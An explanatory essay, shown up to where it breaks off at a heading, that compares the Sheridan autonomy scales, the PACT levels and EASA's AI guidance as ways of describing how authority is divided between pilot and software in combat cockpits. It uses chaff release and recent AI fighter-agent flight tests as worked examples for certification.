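# PACT, the Sheridan scales and EASA's AI levels as descriptions of authority in the combat cockpit

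## What a level of autonomy describes, and what certification asks of it

A level of autonomy is a named step on a scale that describes how a human and a machine divide deciding and acting between them. Engineers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s for undersea vehicles, cars and aircraft, and three of them bear on the combat cockpit. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at MIT published a ten-level scale in 1978, which later human-factors researchers reworked. British fast-jet research produced PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), which has six levels and assigns one to each task. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, sorts systems containing AI into levels in its guidance to developers. Software in a combat cockpit may control one task outright, advise on another and hand either back in the middle of a fight. The practical problem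 is to describe that software in a way that helps the authority that must approve it for flight.

### Combat assistants now flying

A combat assistant is software that advises a combat pilot or carries out some of the pilot's tasks, such as re-routing or defending against missiles. A task is a discrete piece of work, such as releasing chaff, that a designer can assign to the pilot or the machine.

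Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, is a recent example. Helsing (2025) reported flights over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025 in which Centaur controlled a Gripen E, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. The flights rehearsed beyond-visual-range combat, in which the pilots cannot see each other and rely on sensors and long-range missiles. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it chose and flew the combat manoeuvres using data from the Gripen's own sensors. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that there were three flights, and that by the third Centaur was facing a crewed Gripen D, with an airborne early-warning aircraft supporting both sides. The engagements began at various distances, speeds and angles, and in some of them the testers cut off the command-and-control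 data to see how well the agent performed without it.

The pilot kept control of weapon release. The engagements ended with Centaur cueing the pilot to fire simulated missiles. Helsing calls these cues "fire commands", and its announcement also describes Centaur as engaging adversaries, so a reader could take this to mean that the software fires. Within the same few minutes, then, Centaur controlled the manoeuvring but only advised the pilot on shooting.

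According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab has flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E for about two years, on tasks such as area denial and battle damage assessment (working out what a strike has destroyed). Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reported that they have also controlled the aircraft in beyond-visual-range trials. Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only delay was the time Sweden's procurement agency and air force need to absorb them, which he put at months or a few years.

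Other assistants do far less. Lockheed Martin (2026) flight-tested Project Overwatch on the F-35. Its AI model classifies emitters, such as radars, that the aircraft's sensors detect, and shows its own identification on the pilot's display. It does not fly the aircraft or fire weapons. The Jerusalem Post reported that the pilot reviews the output and remains entirely responsible for the final decision.

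### Authority, responsibility and autonomy

Authority is the right to decide or act without the other party's approval. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines it almost the same way, as an "ability" to take decisions that nobody else in the operation has to approve. "Ability" here has to mean permission, because a program may be capable of picking the moment to fire and still have no authority to fire.

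Responsibility is the duty to answer for the outcome, and delegating authority does not transfer it. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, told TWZ that the Gripen E makes many decisions on its own but that the pilot is still its commander. A pilot can therefore be responsible for a manoeuvre that software chose. Whether that is fair depends on whether the pilot had the time and information to stop it. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions regulators may ask developers, but does not answer it.

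Manufacturers use "autonomy" loosely, which makes it harder to distinguish from automation. EASA defines automation as the use of control systems and information technology to reduce the need for human input. An autonomous system, which is much rarer, can change its own goal or intended operating domain without outside intervention or oversight. Most scales of "autonomy" describe automation and authority instead. Helsing describes Centaur as an agent for autonomous air combat, but nothing in the reported flights was autonomous by EASA's definition, because people set the scenario and the goal, and a pilot turned the software on. Centaur's manoeuvring is closer to what EASA calls "advanced automation", in which a system functions without human intervention under specified conditions, though even that term is generous because a safety pilot was present.

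### One missile warning, divided four ways

Suppose a sensor reports a radar-guided missile eight seconds from the aircraft. The task is to release chaff, a cloud of metal-coated fibres that gives the missile's radar a false target. A designer could divide the work in at least four ways.

| Division of the task | What the software does | What the pilot does | If the pilot does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
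| Advising | Shows a recommendation to release chaff | Decides, then presses the release | No chaff |
| Acting after consent | Prepares a release and requests approval | Approves or refuses | No chaff |
| Acting unless stopped | Announces a release in two seconds | Can cancel it | Chaff goes out |
| Acting alone | Releases the chaff | Has no part in the release and may hear of it afterwards | Chaff goes out |

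The last column matters most because a pilot in a hard turn may be silent for reasons that have nothing to do with chaff. If the software only advises, or waits for consent, that silence can lead to the loss of the aircraft. If it acts unless stopped, or acts alone, silence does no harm when the missile is real, but a false warning uses up chaff that the pilot may need later.

Advice and consent leave the pilot with different work, although they look alike in that column. A pilot who receives advice must still select and release the chaff, whereas one who consents presses once and the software does the rest. That saves time but also makes it easier to approve by reflex. Even software that only advises makes part of the decision. EASA defines decision-making as selecting one course of action from several, and software that recommends chaff has already narrowed the options to one. The same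 is true of Overwatch when it labels an emitter.

A two-second window to cancel an action gives the pilot real authority only if that is long enough to read the announcement, doubt it and find the button. Otherwise the software is acting alone, whatever the design is labelled. These distinctions also apply to systems without AI. For example, the AN/ALE-47, a chaff and flare dispenser on the F-16 and many other aircraft, has manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes.

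The division can also change during a flight. In adaptable automation, only the human changes the level. In adaptive automation, the machine changes it under set rules. For example, it might start releasing chaff without the pilot's consent once a missile is less than five seconds away. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, described a simple adaptable arrangement on F-16s modified under the VENOM programme. The pilot passes control between human and AI with one switch, and stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. This design is sensible for a test aircraft, but a two-position switch cannot by itself specify an arrangement in which the software flies, the pilot controls the weapons and chaff release requires the pilot's consent.

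### What a certifier has to establish

Airworthiness certification is an authority's formal finding that an aircraft design meets a set of safety requirements. EASA certifies civil aircraft in the European Union, while military authorities certify military aircraft under their own rules. No one can test complex software in every possible situation, so certifiers also examine how its developers worked. Development assurance is EASA's term for the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. An assurance level sets how rigorous that work must be. Engineers assign each function a level based on the worst effect its failure could have. In civil practice the levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. DO-178C, the civil standard for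 airborne software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

An assurance level and a level of autonomy measure different things. Fly-by-wire software turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. It makes no tactical choices, but it needs the strictest assurance level because the aircraft may be lost if it fails. Software that logs engine data for the ground crew works entirely on its own and may need very little assurance.

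Giving a system more authority affects the evidence needed for certification mainly by removing a person who might have caught an error. A pilot can ignore mistaken advice to release chaff, but a mistaken automatic release goes straight to the dispenser. EASA's conference paper says that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. It adds that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. That exemption would be hard to apply in a cockpit, because a pilot who could be killed within eight seconds has no time to verify the output fully. The same paper warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

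The Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical functions, and AIN links the speed with which Saab can deploy agents to that separation. The separation should help keep a software fault in an agent from affecting the flight controls. It does not prevent bad decisions by an agent that is working normally, and an agent with authority to manoeuvre could fly a healthy aircraft into the path of a missile.

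A system's behaviour can also change between flights while its level of autonomy stays the same. During the Overwatch test, Lockheed Martin engineers labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. The retrained model behaved differently but had the same authority, so a certifier could not have told from its level of autonomy that the evidence from the earlier model might no longer hold.

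Civil guidance does not yet fully cover the way developers build such agents. Centaur learned through trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good results, a technique called reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) added this technique to its guidance in a draft third issue of the concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026.

### Three uses of a scale

Designers, pilots and certifiers all use scales of autonomy, and a scale that suits one of them can be nearly useless to another.

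A designer can use a scale as a list of options. Chaff release alone has four, which a simulator trial can compare for speed, errors and the pilot's workload. The scale can make fine distinctions at this stage, because nobody has to remember them in combat. The designer also needs to separate choosing an action from carrying it out, since software may be good at one and poor at the other.

Pilots need to know whether a task is currently theirs or the software's. A pilot who thinks the software will release chaff, when it is only advising, will wait for a release that never comes. The opposite mistake is less deadly, but it wastes the pilot's attention on a task the software is already handling. A scale for this purpose should have few levels with plain meanings, not ten that differ slightly in the consent they require, and the display has to show the current level.

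A certifier uses a scale to judge, before the aircraft takes off, how much evidence to demand. This requires knowing the most authority the software can ever hold, the conditions under which it can acquire that authority, and what a failure would then do. The level in force at a given moment in a fight is little help. The boundaries between levels also need to be clear, because if two assessors can place the same system in different classes, a certifier cannot safely use those classes to decide how much evidence its developer must produce.

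These needs conflict most when levels can change, because the freedom that lets a pilot hand over the right task at the right moment also makes the system hard to approve. Three tasks with four possible divisions each give 4³, or 64, combinations. Twelve tasks give 4¹², which is nearly 17 million. Most of those combinations would never occur, but a certifier can disregard them only if the design rules them out.

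### Five questions for every scheme

Five questions bring out how the Sheridan scales, PACT and EASA's levels differ on these points.

1. To what does a level attach? It could be a task, a function such as gathering information or choosing an action, or a whole system. Centaur held the manoeuvring and advised on the shooting, so one level for the whole system would misdescribe at least one of those tasks.

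2. Can it change in flight? A fixed level is easier to assess. It may also be wrong for much of a mission, since a pilot with nothing else to do can easily approve a chaff release that the same pilot would miss in a turning fight.

3. Who or what may change it? The answer separates adaptable from adaptive automation. It also settles whether software can increase its own authority, which a certifier will want to know early.

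4. What limits the change? A scheme might allow only certain levels for a given task, or require a specific trigger before a level moves. Without limits of some kind, every combination is possible and the certifier has to consider them all.

5. What evidence follows from it? A level may bring with it a list of things that the developer must demonstrate. If it brings none, the certifier has to work out the demand separately, from how severe a failure would be.

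## The Sheridan scales, from ten levels to four functions

The oldest of the three schemes came from work on undersea robots. By the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and remotely operated vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms offered a safer but clumsier substitute. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator could control such a vehicle and how much of the work a computer could take over. They proposed supervisory control, in which a person gives the machine a task, monitors it and steps in when necessary. They did not expect the computer to do all the work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, quote Sheridan and Verplank's admission that nobody yet had fully autonomous machines or knew how to build them.

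An experimental arm at MIT worked this way. Its operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, save it and start it later with one button. The computer then had authority over each turn. It turned the nut, pulled on it, measured the resistance and, if the nut still held, turned it again. The operator kept authority over the job as a whole and could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator.

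### The ten levels in 1978 and in 2000

Sheridan and Verplank set out their ten levels in a three-page table. Johnson and colleagues report that it listed the human's actions beside the computer's, with arrows from each action to the one that depended on it. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Most engineers know a much shorter list, published 22 years later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The short list keeps the ten numbers, drops the human's column and changes several of the definitions.

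| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The human does the whole job, then hands it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the human may ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not take | The computer suggests one option |
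| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | The same |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | The computer acts after a limited time for a veto |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the human what it did | The same |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | The same |
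| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human if it decides to | The same |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all | The computer decides everything and ignores the human |

In the 1978 scale, a machine did the physical work even at level 1, because nobody could reach the seabed by hand. PetroWiki, an oil-industry encyclopaedia that stays close to the early wording, describes this level as the human doing everything except the actual operation. By 2000, level 1 meant that the computer gave no help. The later list also added a level for narrowing the options to a few, so software that recommends one option from a list moved from level 3 to level 4.

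The change to level 6 matters more in a cockpit. The 1978 list gives the human "plenty of time" to stop the computer, while the 2000 list gives only a restricted time. Software that announces a chaff release and waits two seconds before acting fits level 6 in the 2000 list. It fits no level in the 1978 list, because two seconds is not plenty of time and level 7 has the computer report only after it has acted. Describing a system as "level 6" without naming the list therefore does not establish that the pilot could stop it.

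### One chaff release, level by level

In the earlier example, a radar-guided missile is eight seconds away. If the dispenser can release chaff in several patterns, such as one large burst or a string of small ones, the pilot or the software has to choose a pattern and release it.

At level 1, in the 1978 wording, the pilot picks the pattern and presses the release, and the dispenser ejects the cartridges. At level 2 the display lists the patterns that might work against this missile. At level 3 it also marks one as the best. At level 4 the software selects one pattern, and the pilot sets the dispenser to that pattern or does something else. At level 5 the pilot has much less to do, because the software does the rest once the pilot approves its choice with one press.

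From level 6 upwards, the software releases the chaff even if the pilot does nothing. At level 6 it announces the release early enough for the pilot to cancel it. At level 7 it releases the chaff and then reports the pattern and the number of cartridges remaining. At level 8 the pilot has to call up that information. At level 9 the software reports only when it decides the pilot should know, perhaps because the dispenser is nearly empty.

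Level 10 is the only level in the 1978 wording at which the computer decides whether the job needs doing. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the original table only the human can ask for options, so the human always starts the activity. On a strict reading, levels 7 to 9 describe a pilot who calls for a defence and software that then carries it out. A dispenser that starts itself when a sensor detects a missile belongs at level 10, even if it reports every cartridge to the pilot. This is hard to tell from the short list, which describes level 10 as the computer ignoring the human.

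### What the ten levels mix together

The scale combines several kinds of change. The source of the options changes between levels 1 and 2. Levels 3 and 4 shift the choice towards the computer, and at level 5 the computer also carries it out if the human consents. Level 6 replaces consent with a chance to object, and level 7 removes that chance. Levels 8 and 9 change only what the human is told afterwards, and level 10 also lets the computer decide whether to act at all.

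A higher level therefore does not always mean more authority. Software at levels 7 and 8 has the same authority to release chaff, since it does so without asking the pilot at either level, but at level 8 the pilot knows less about what has been released. That can be dangerous, because a pilot who does not know that the dispenser is empty may plan the next manoeuvre around chaff that is no longer available. This is a fault in the display, and it can be fixed without changing the software's authority.

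Johnson and colleagues trace the mixture to six elements in the original table: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Getting, selecting and starting are parts of the task, while the other three are exchanges between two partners. The order of the elements is also doubtful, because selecting an action may not be a greater power than listing options. If software filters the list and the pilot has no other source of options, the filter may determine the outcome before the pilot chooses.

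The elements can also combine in more ways than the ten levels cover. Suppose that either the human or the computer can produce the options, and either can choose among them. The computer might never start the action, start it after consent, start it unless stopped, or start it alone. Afterwards it might always report, report on request, or report at its own discretion. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 48 arrangements. Some make no sense, but the list also omits some useful ones. For example, a pilot could choose the chaff pattern before take-off and leave the moment of release to the software, but none of the ten levels has the human choosing and the computer acting alone.

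Sheridan and Verplank knew their list was incomplete, and a footnote to the table allowed for variations. Johnson and colleagues use that freedom to build a level 6 with the reporting rule of level 8, so that the computer gives warning before it acts but reports afterwards only on request. Endsley and Kaber (1999) defined levels more systematically in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They assigned each of four roles (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) to the human, the computer or both together. This gives 3⁴, or 81, combinations, from which they chose ten levels. Their scheme shows who performs each role at each level, but it leaves out most of the possible combinations.

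### Four functions instead of one ladder

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem by splitting the work into four functions before assigning any level. The functions are based on a simple account of how people process information: acquiring information (sensing and sorting incoming data), analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system has a profile of four values.

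The ten-level list describes only the deciding function. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reprints it under its full title, "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection". For the other three functions, the model has a range from low to high, with examples but no numbered levels. Automated acquisition might move a sensor at a low level, rank the sensor's data at a higher one, and hide some of the data at a higher one still. Automated analysis might project a trend at a low level and combine many measurements into one assessment at a high level. For acting, the level depends on how much of the physical work the machine does in place of a person's hand or voice.

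A missile-warning system that recommends chaff might have this profile:

| Function | What the software does | What the pilot does | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Scans for radar signals and ranks them by urgency | Looks outside and listens to the radio | High |
| Analysing information | Identifies the missile's radar and estimates the time to impact | Judges whether the warning makes sense | High |
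| Deciding | Recommends one chaff pattern | Accepts it or picks another | 4 of 10 |
| Acting | Times and ejects the cartridges | Sets the pattern and presses the release | Medium |

On the ten-level list, this system is a level 4, and so is a much cruder one in which the pilot identifies the threat from raw signals on a screen, types it in and receives the same advice. But their risks differ. If the automated analysis mistakes a friendly radar for a missile, the pilot receives a confident recommendation based on a false premise and has almost no way to check it. The profile at least shows that analysis is highly automated even though decision is only modestly so. Project Overwatch, the F-35 software that labels radar emitters, is a starker example because all of its influence comes through analysis.

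Parasuraman and colleagues gave the example of the US Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles. It had fairly high automation in the first three functions and low automation in acting, which left the final execution to a person. Centaur's division of the shooting task on the Gripen E looks similar, since the software cued the shot and the pilot fired.

These examples also reveal a flaw in the model. It treats the four functions as separate, so a system should be able to combine any level of decision with any level of action. But from level 5 upwards, every entry on the decision list has the computer carrying out the action. If the list is read literally, a system that leaves execution to a person cannot rise above level 4 for deciding, even if it has effectively made the decision for them.

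### Choosing a level, and changing it

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They proposed an iterative procedure in which the designer selects a function and a provisional level, then examines the effect on the person who will work with the automation. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and revises the level. The procedure may produce a range of suitable levels rather than a single correct one.

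For the chaff dispenser, the primary criteria conflict. Automatic release relieves a busy pilot, which favours a high level. But a pilot who never makes the decision may stop watching the warnings and lose practice in judging them, which favours a lower one. The choice then depends on both the reliability of the warnings and the consequences of error. If one warning in twenty is real, automatic release wastes nineteen bursts for every useful one. That may be acceptable on a short raid, when a missed missile could destroy the aircraft, but not on a long patrol, when the dispenser might be empty before the real missile arrives. The same error rate would rule out automatic firing at other aircraft in almost any circumstances.

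The 2000 paper accepts high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis where the automation is reliable, but for decisions it reserves them mostly for cases where an error would do little harm. It makes an exception for emergencies too fast for a person to handle. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system fits that exception. It takes control and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot is about to hit the ground and has not reacted. An eight-second missile warning is a harder case, because the pilot sometimes has time to respond.

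Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that levels of automation need not stay fixed after design. In one of their examples of adaptive automation, the system could raise all of a combat aircraft's defensive measures to a high level of automation when the pilot begins a "pop-up" attack, a sudden climb from low altitude to release a weapon. Otherwise they would stay at a low level or switched off. A pilot's mental workload could also be a trigger. The paper presents these as possibilities and gives no general rule for choosing triggers or for handing the work back.

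### How the two versions answer the five questions

| Question | Ten levels, 1978 | Four functions, 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To what does a level attach? | One decision step | One of four functions in a system |
| Can it change in flight? | The list has no changes of level | Yes, in adaptive automation |
| Who or what may change it? | No answer, though the human supervises | The machine may, but the model names no one with the final say |
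| What limits the change? | Nothing | The designer's upper and lower bounds, if the designer builds them in |
| What evidence follows from it? | None | Studies of human performance, reliability and the cost of errors |

Both versions can describe authority task by task. This is the only correct use of the 1978 scale, because its title restricts it to one step. A pilot could simultaneously have level 5 for chaff, level 2 for re-routing and level 10 for avoiding the ground. Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers stretched the scale to cover whole systems and teams, and they quote Sheridan, who was surprised that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Describing a combat assistant with a single number is therefore a misuse of the scale, though a common one.

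The 2000 model makes the misuse easier because its profiles describe whole systems. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen and advised on shooting, so a profile of Centaur as a whole would need two different values for deciding and two for acting. An engineer could still draw one profile for manoeuvring and another for shooting. Twelve tasks would then need 48 values, and the engineer would have to define what "high" means for 36 of them because only the deciding function has numbered levels, so two assessors could easily disagree.

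Neither version specifies who may move a task from one level to another. The omission is odd in the 1978 report, because Sheridan and Verplank thought carefully about handing work back and forth. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes their distinction between sharing control, where the human and the computer work on a task at the same time, and trading control, where they work on it at different times. The operator of the MIT arm traded control by pulling the stick. Yet the ten levels describe how a step is divided after someone has chosen the division, and none of them covers that choice.

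The omission hardly mattered on the seabed, where an operator could stop the arm and think, but it matters a great deal for chaff. Suppose a dispenser moves from level 5 to level 7 when a missile is five seconds away. Both numbers are accurate, but they do not show whether the pilot agreed to the rule, can block the change or will get the decision back once the missile has passed. A certifier with only the two numbers could not distinguish a rule the pilot set before take-off from one the software applies on its own.

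### The case against levels

Johnson, Bradshaw, Paul Feltovich and their colleagues argue that designers should begin with interdependence, meaning what each partner needs from the other, and that a scale of levels directs attention to how much the machine can do without help. They use autonomy in two senses, self-sufficiency (the ability to do a job unaided) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A level 6 machine is fully self-sufficient, since it can do every part of the task, but it has no self-directedness, because it acts only at a human's request. Its place near the middle of a ten-level scale makes it look half autonomous.

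They then rework level 6 as a list of needs. The computer depends on the human for a request, preferences, limits on what it may do and approval. The human depends on the computer for a ranking of the options, the reasons behind its choice, its confidence and progress updates. Some of these needs are "soft", meaning the task can go ahead without them but goes better with them. While doing this, they notice that the original table includes no way for the human to stop the computer, although level 6 depends on one.

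The argument clearly applies to chaff. Two dispensers that wait for the pilot's approval are both at level 5, even if one displays the software's confidence in the warning and the chaff remaining while the other displays only a flashing button. Only the first display gives the pilot some basis for refusing. A certifier checking whether the pilot's consent was a real safeguard would learn much more from the list of needs than from the level.

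The list does not replace a statement of authority. A pilot may have every piece of information on it and still need to know whether the system will release the chaff if the pilot does not respond. Johnson and colleagues' example keeps "approve action" among its elements, so their analysis still includes the division of authority as one entry among several. They also concede that the analysis becomes much more complex beyond a single step, and a combat aircraft runs many steps at once. They argue convincingly that a level is not a complete description, but their case against recording authority at all is much weaker, and they probably do not mean to make one.

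Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher, objected to dividing complicated interactions into discrete levels. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises his argument. Miller accepted that the division can isolate some causes of good or bad human performance, but argued that it discards details a designer needs, especially how the partners negotiate who does what, which depends on a shared understanding of the task. For example, a pilot might want automatic chaff only when the missile is close, plenty of cartridges remain and the release would not endanger a friendly aircraft nearby. Level 7 describes the automatic release but omits all three conditions. An engineer can write them down next to the level, which partly answers Miller, but the useful information is then in the conditions rather than the level.

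Neelam Naikar's objection applies directly to a task that passes between human and machine. In Kaber's summary, she held that levels describe who does what at present, whereas the designer of a flexible system needs to know who can do what. A dispenser may be at level 5 now and have permission to go to level 7, while another at level 5 must stay there. A certifier needs to know the range each is permitted, but the two look identical on either Sheridan scale until one of them acts alone.

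The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) rejected the assumption that more automation means less human control. He put the two on separate axes and argued that good design should aim for a lot of both. A dispenser that fires automatically under conditions the pilot has set, shows its status and stops at one press would have high automation and fairly high human control. On the ten-level list it would only have a high number. The two axes work well for a designer who has time to build in such controls. But the pilot cannot use most of them in the last two seconds before impact, when more automation again means less human control.

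*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration working group, which found that several airlines had based their cockpit policies on a strict hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations did not fit a single order from low to high. The airlines instead let pilots choose suitable combinations. The paper also describes a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

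The airlines' experience is evidence against using one scale for a whole cockpit. It is weaker evidence against applying a scale to each task, because the working group's complaint was that the features vary separately. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this defence and argue that if researchers keep adding scales for different functions and circumstances, they will end up with descriptions of unique situations and no general predictions for designers. Losing those predictions is serious for a scientist who wants to forecast human behaviour, but it may be acceptable to a certifier, who needs an accurate description of one particular aircraft.

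### How the defenders replied

Much of this argument took place in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber opened it with a paper that defended levels and listed the complaints against them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports three of the complaints: designers should not use some levels at all, levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome, and levels address the wrong design question.

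Kaber's defence of levels was largely practical. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he argued that levels are handy and that researchers should keep them until they have something better. He wanted more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a handy model with poor predictions is of little use for safety-critical design, and that waiting for a replacement discourages people from looking for one. Their argument is stronger on prediction, although that depends on experiments whose results conflict. Kaber's point holds up better for description, because an engineer still has to write down somewhere that the chaff will go out unless the pilot objects.

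Christopher Wickens, one of the three who devised the 2000 model, defended it by changing what it measures to a "degree of automation" that depends on stages and levels together. A system has a higher degree if it automates later functions, such as deciding, or automates any function more fully. He granted that people do not respond smoothly as the degree rises, and according to Kaber he thought the model needed both simplifying and elaborating to account for the jumps. A smooth measure of degree would hide the jump that matters most for chaff, between levels 5 and 6, where the pilot's silence changes from refusal to permission.

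Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, kept levels but reduced their importance. Her model of how people oversee autonomous systems includes the level of automation as one variable, alongside interface design and how the human and the system interact. This answers much of Johnson and colleagues' criticism, since the model can account for confidence displays and status reports separately from the level. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, was more critical. Kaber reports her view that levels are useful to designers only for classifying systems.

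Sheridan himself conceded most of the argument. In his commentary for the special issue, which EE World quotes, he doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. He expected the design of large systems to remain mostly experience, art and repeated trial and error. This view is far from the "objective basis" that he, Parasuraman and Wickens had hoped to provide in 2000, but it is consistent with the 1978 report, in which the ten levels described a designer's options without ranking them.

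## The six PACT levels and the contract behind each task

British researchers developed PACT for fast jets around 2000. Unlike the Sheridan scales, it specifies who may change a task's level and when. Each task has its own level, and before take-off the pilot agrees which other levels the task may take and what will trigger a change. The software can change a level in flight only under these rules.

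### The override that pilots resisted

PACT grew out of concern about pilots who became unable to fly in mid-air. From the late 1980s, specialists in aviation medicine and human factors worried about crews who blacked out in hard turns or suffered spatial disorientation, losing their sense of which way was up. Disorientation accounted for a fifth of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000, and those accidents killed 60 people. Researchers proposed a "safety net", a system that would detect a pilot in trouble, take over the aircraft and hand it back once the pilot had recovered.

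*From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* (Taylor, Brown and Dickson, 2002) reports that most pilots accepted the idea only guardedly. They doubted that the monitoring would be reliable or the interventions tactically useful, and the override itself "proved hard to sell". These doubts were reasonable, because a pilot straining silently through a hard turn to escape a missile may look much like one who is about to pass out, and software that levelled the wings at that moment would make the aircraft easier to hit.

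Engineers put parts of the safety net into service, including ground-collision warnings and automatic protection against high acceleration, but nobody had fielded all of it by 2002. Taylor and colleagues wanted a version that would, if possible, preserve the pilot's authority.

The UK Ministry of Defence funded the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year research project at the Centre for Human Sciences in Farnborough. The centre was part of the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), then the ministry's research arm. The project focused on helping an overloaded pilot rather than an unconscious one. If a missile site appeared without warning, for example, the software would help the pilot defend the aircraft and plan a new route. One part of the software assessed the situation and recommended actions, and another estimated how well the pilot was coping. A third, the Tasking Interface Manager,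 tracked the mission plan and used the PACT levels to manage which tasks the software performed.

The idea of a tasking interface drew on the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a 1990s programme to build a computer assistant for helicopter crews. The pilot gives the software a job by stating a goal, a partial plan or a constraint, much as one would brief another skilled crew member. The software then does the job while the pilot keeps control of the mission. This works only if the pilot and the software use the same breakdown of the mission into tasks. PACT assigns a level to each task in that breakdown, so chaff and re-routing can have different levels at the same time.

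Christopher Miller worked on both projects. He was the first author of a 1999 paper on the Associate's cockpit software, and in 2000 he wrote about the British tasking interface with two of its developers. He later objected that discrete levels discard details a designer needs. This objection applies less to PACT than to the Sheridan scales, because PACT records both the level and the conditions for changing it.

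### What each level permits

PACT has six levels in three modes. The commanded and automatic modes have one level each, and the assisted mode has four. Engineers call the table that defines the levels the Bonner-Taylor framework, after Robert Taylor and his colleague M. C. Bonner.

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot keeps | What the pilot hears or sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
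| 0, Commanded | Nothing | Full authority | Nothing from the computer, since the pilot is doing the task |
| 1, At Call | Give advice when the pilot asks | Full authority | Advice on request |
| 2, Advisory | Give advice without a request | The choice of whether to accept the advice, and the action itself | Advice before the action |
| 3, In Support | Give advice, and act if the pilot authorises it | Acceptance of the advice and authorisation of the action | Advice before the action, a report on it, and a warning if it fails |
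| 4, Direct Support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | The power to revoke | A report on the action, and a warning if it fails |
| 5, Automatic | Act alone | The power to interrupt | Whether the automation is on, warnings of failure, and other details only if required |

If a fuel leak forces a re-route, for example, the pilot works out the new route alone at level 0. At level 1 the software calculates routes when the pilot asks for them, and at level 2 it offers them unprompted. The project's demonstration had re-routing at level 2, with the software displaying two routes and recommending one. At level 3 it would also carry out the change once the pilot approved. At level 4 it would announce the new route and turn onto it unless the pilot objected. At level 5 it would make the turn without asking, though the pilot could interrupt.

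Between levels 3 and 4, the pilot's silence changes from meaning refusal to meaning permission, as it does between levels 5 and 6 on the Sheridan scale. PACT marks the change more clearly, by describing the pilot as backed up by the computer at level 3 and the computer as backed up by the pilot at level 4.

The power to interrupt at level 5 gives the pilot more control over some tasks than others. An automatic evasive turn lasts several seconds, so a pilot who dislikes it can push the stick the other way. A burst of chaff is released almost instantly, so a pilot who reacts to it can only prevent the next one. The framework uses the word "interrupt" for both cases despite this difference in control.

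The information the pilot receives also depends on the PACT level. Level 3 produces the most messages, because the pilot gets advice before each action and a report after it. A pilot with ten tasks at level 3 could have more to read than one who did half of them by hand. Level 5 produces far fewer messages, but as at the higher Sheridan levels, the pilot may not know how much chaff remains.

The entry for level 4 lists reports and failure warnings but omits the advance notice a pilot needs to revoke an action. The demonstration cockpit gave this notice with the message "About to Chaff". The framework sets no minimum time between such a message and the action, so a system that gives the pilot ten seconds to object and a system that gives one second could both be at level 4.

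### Why the names come from the army

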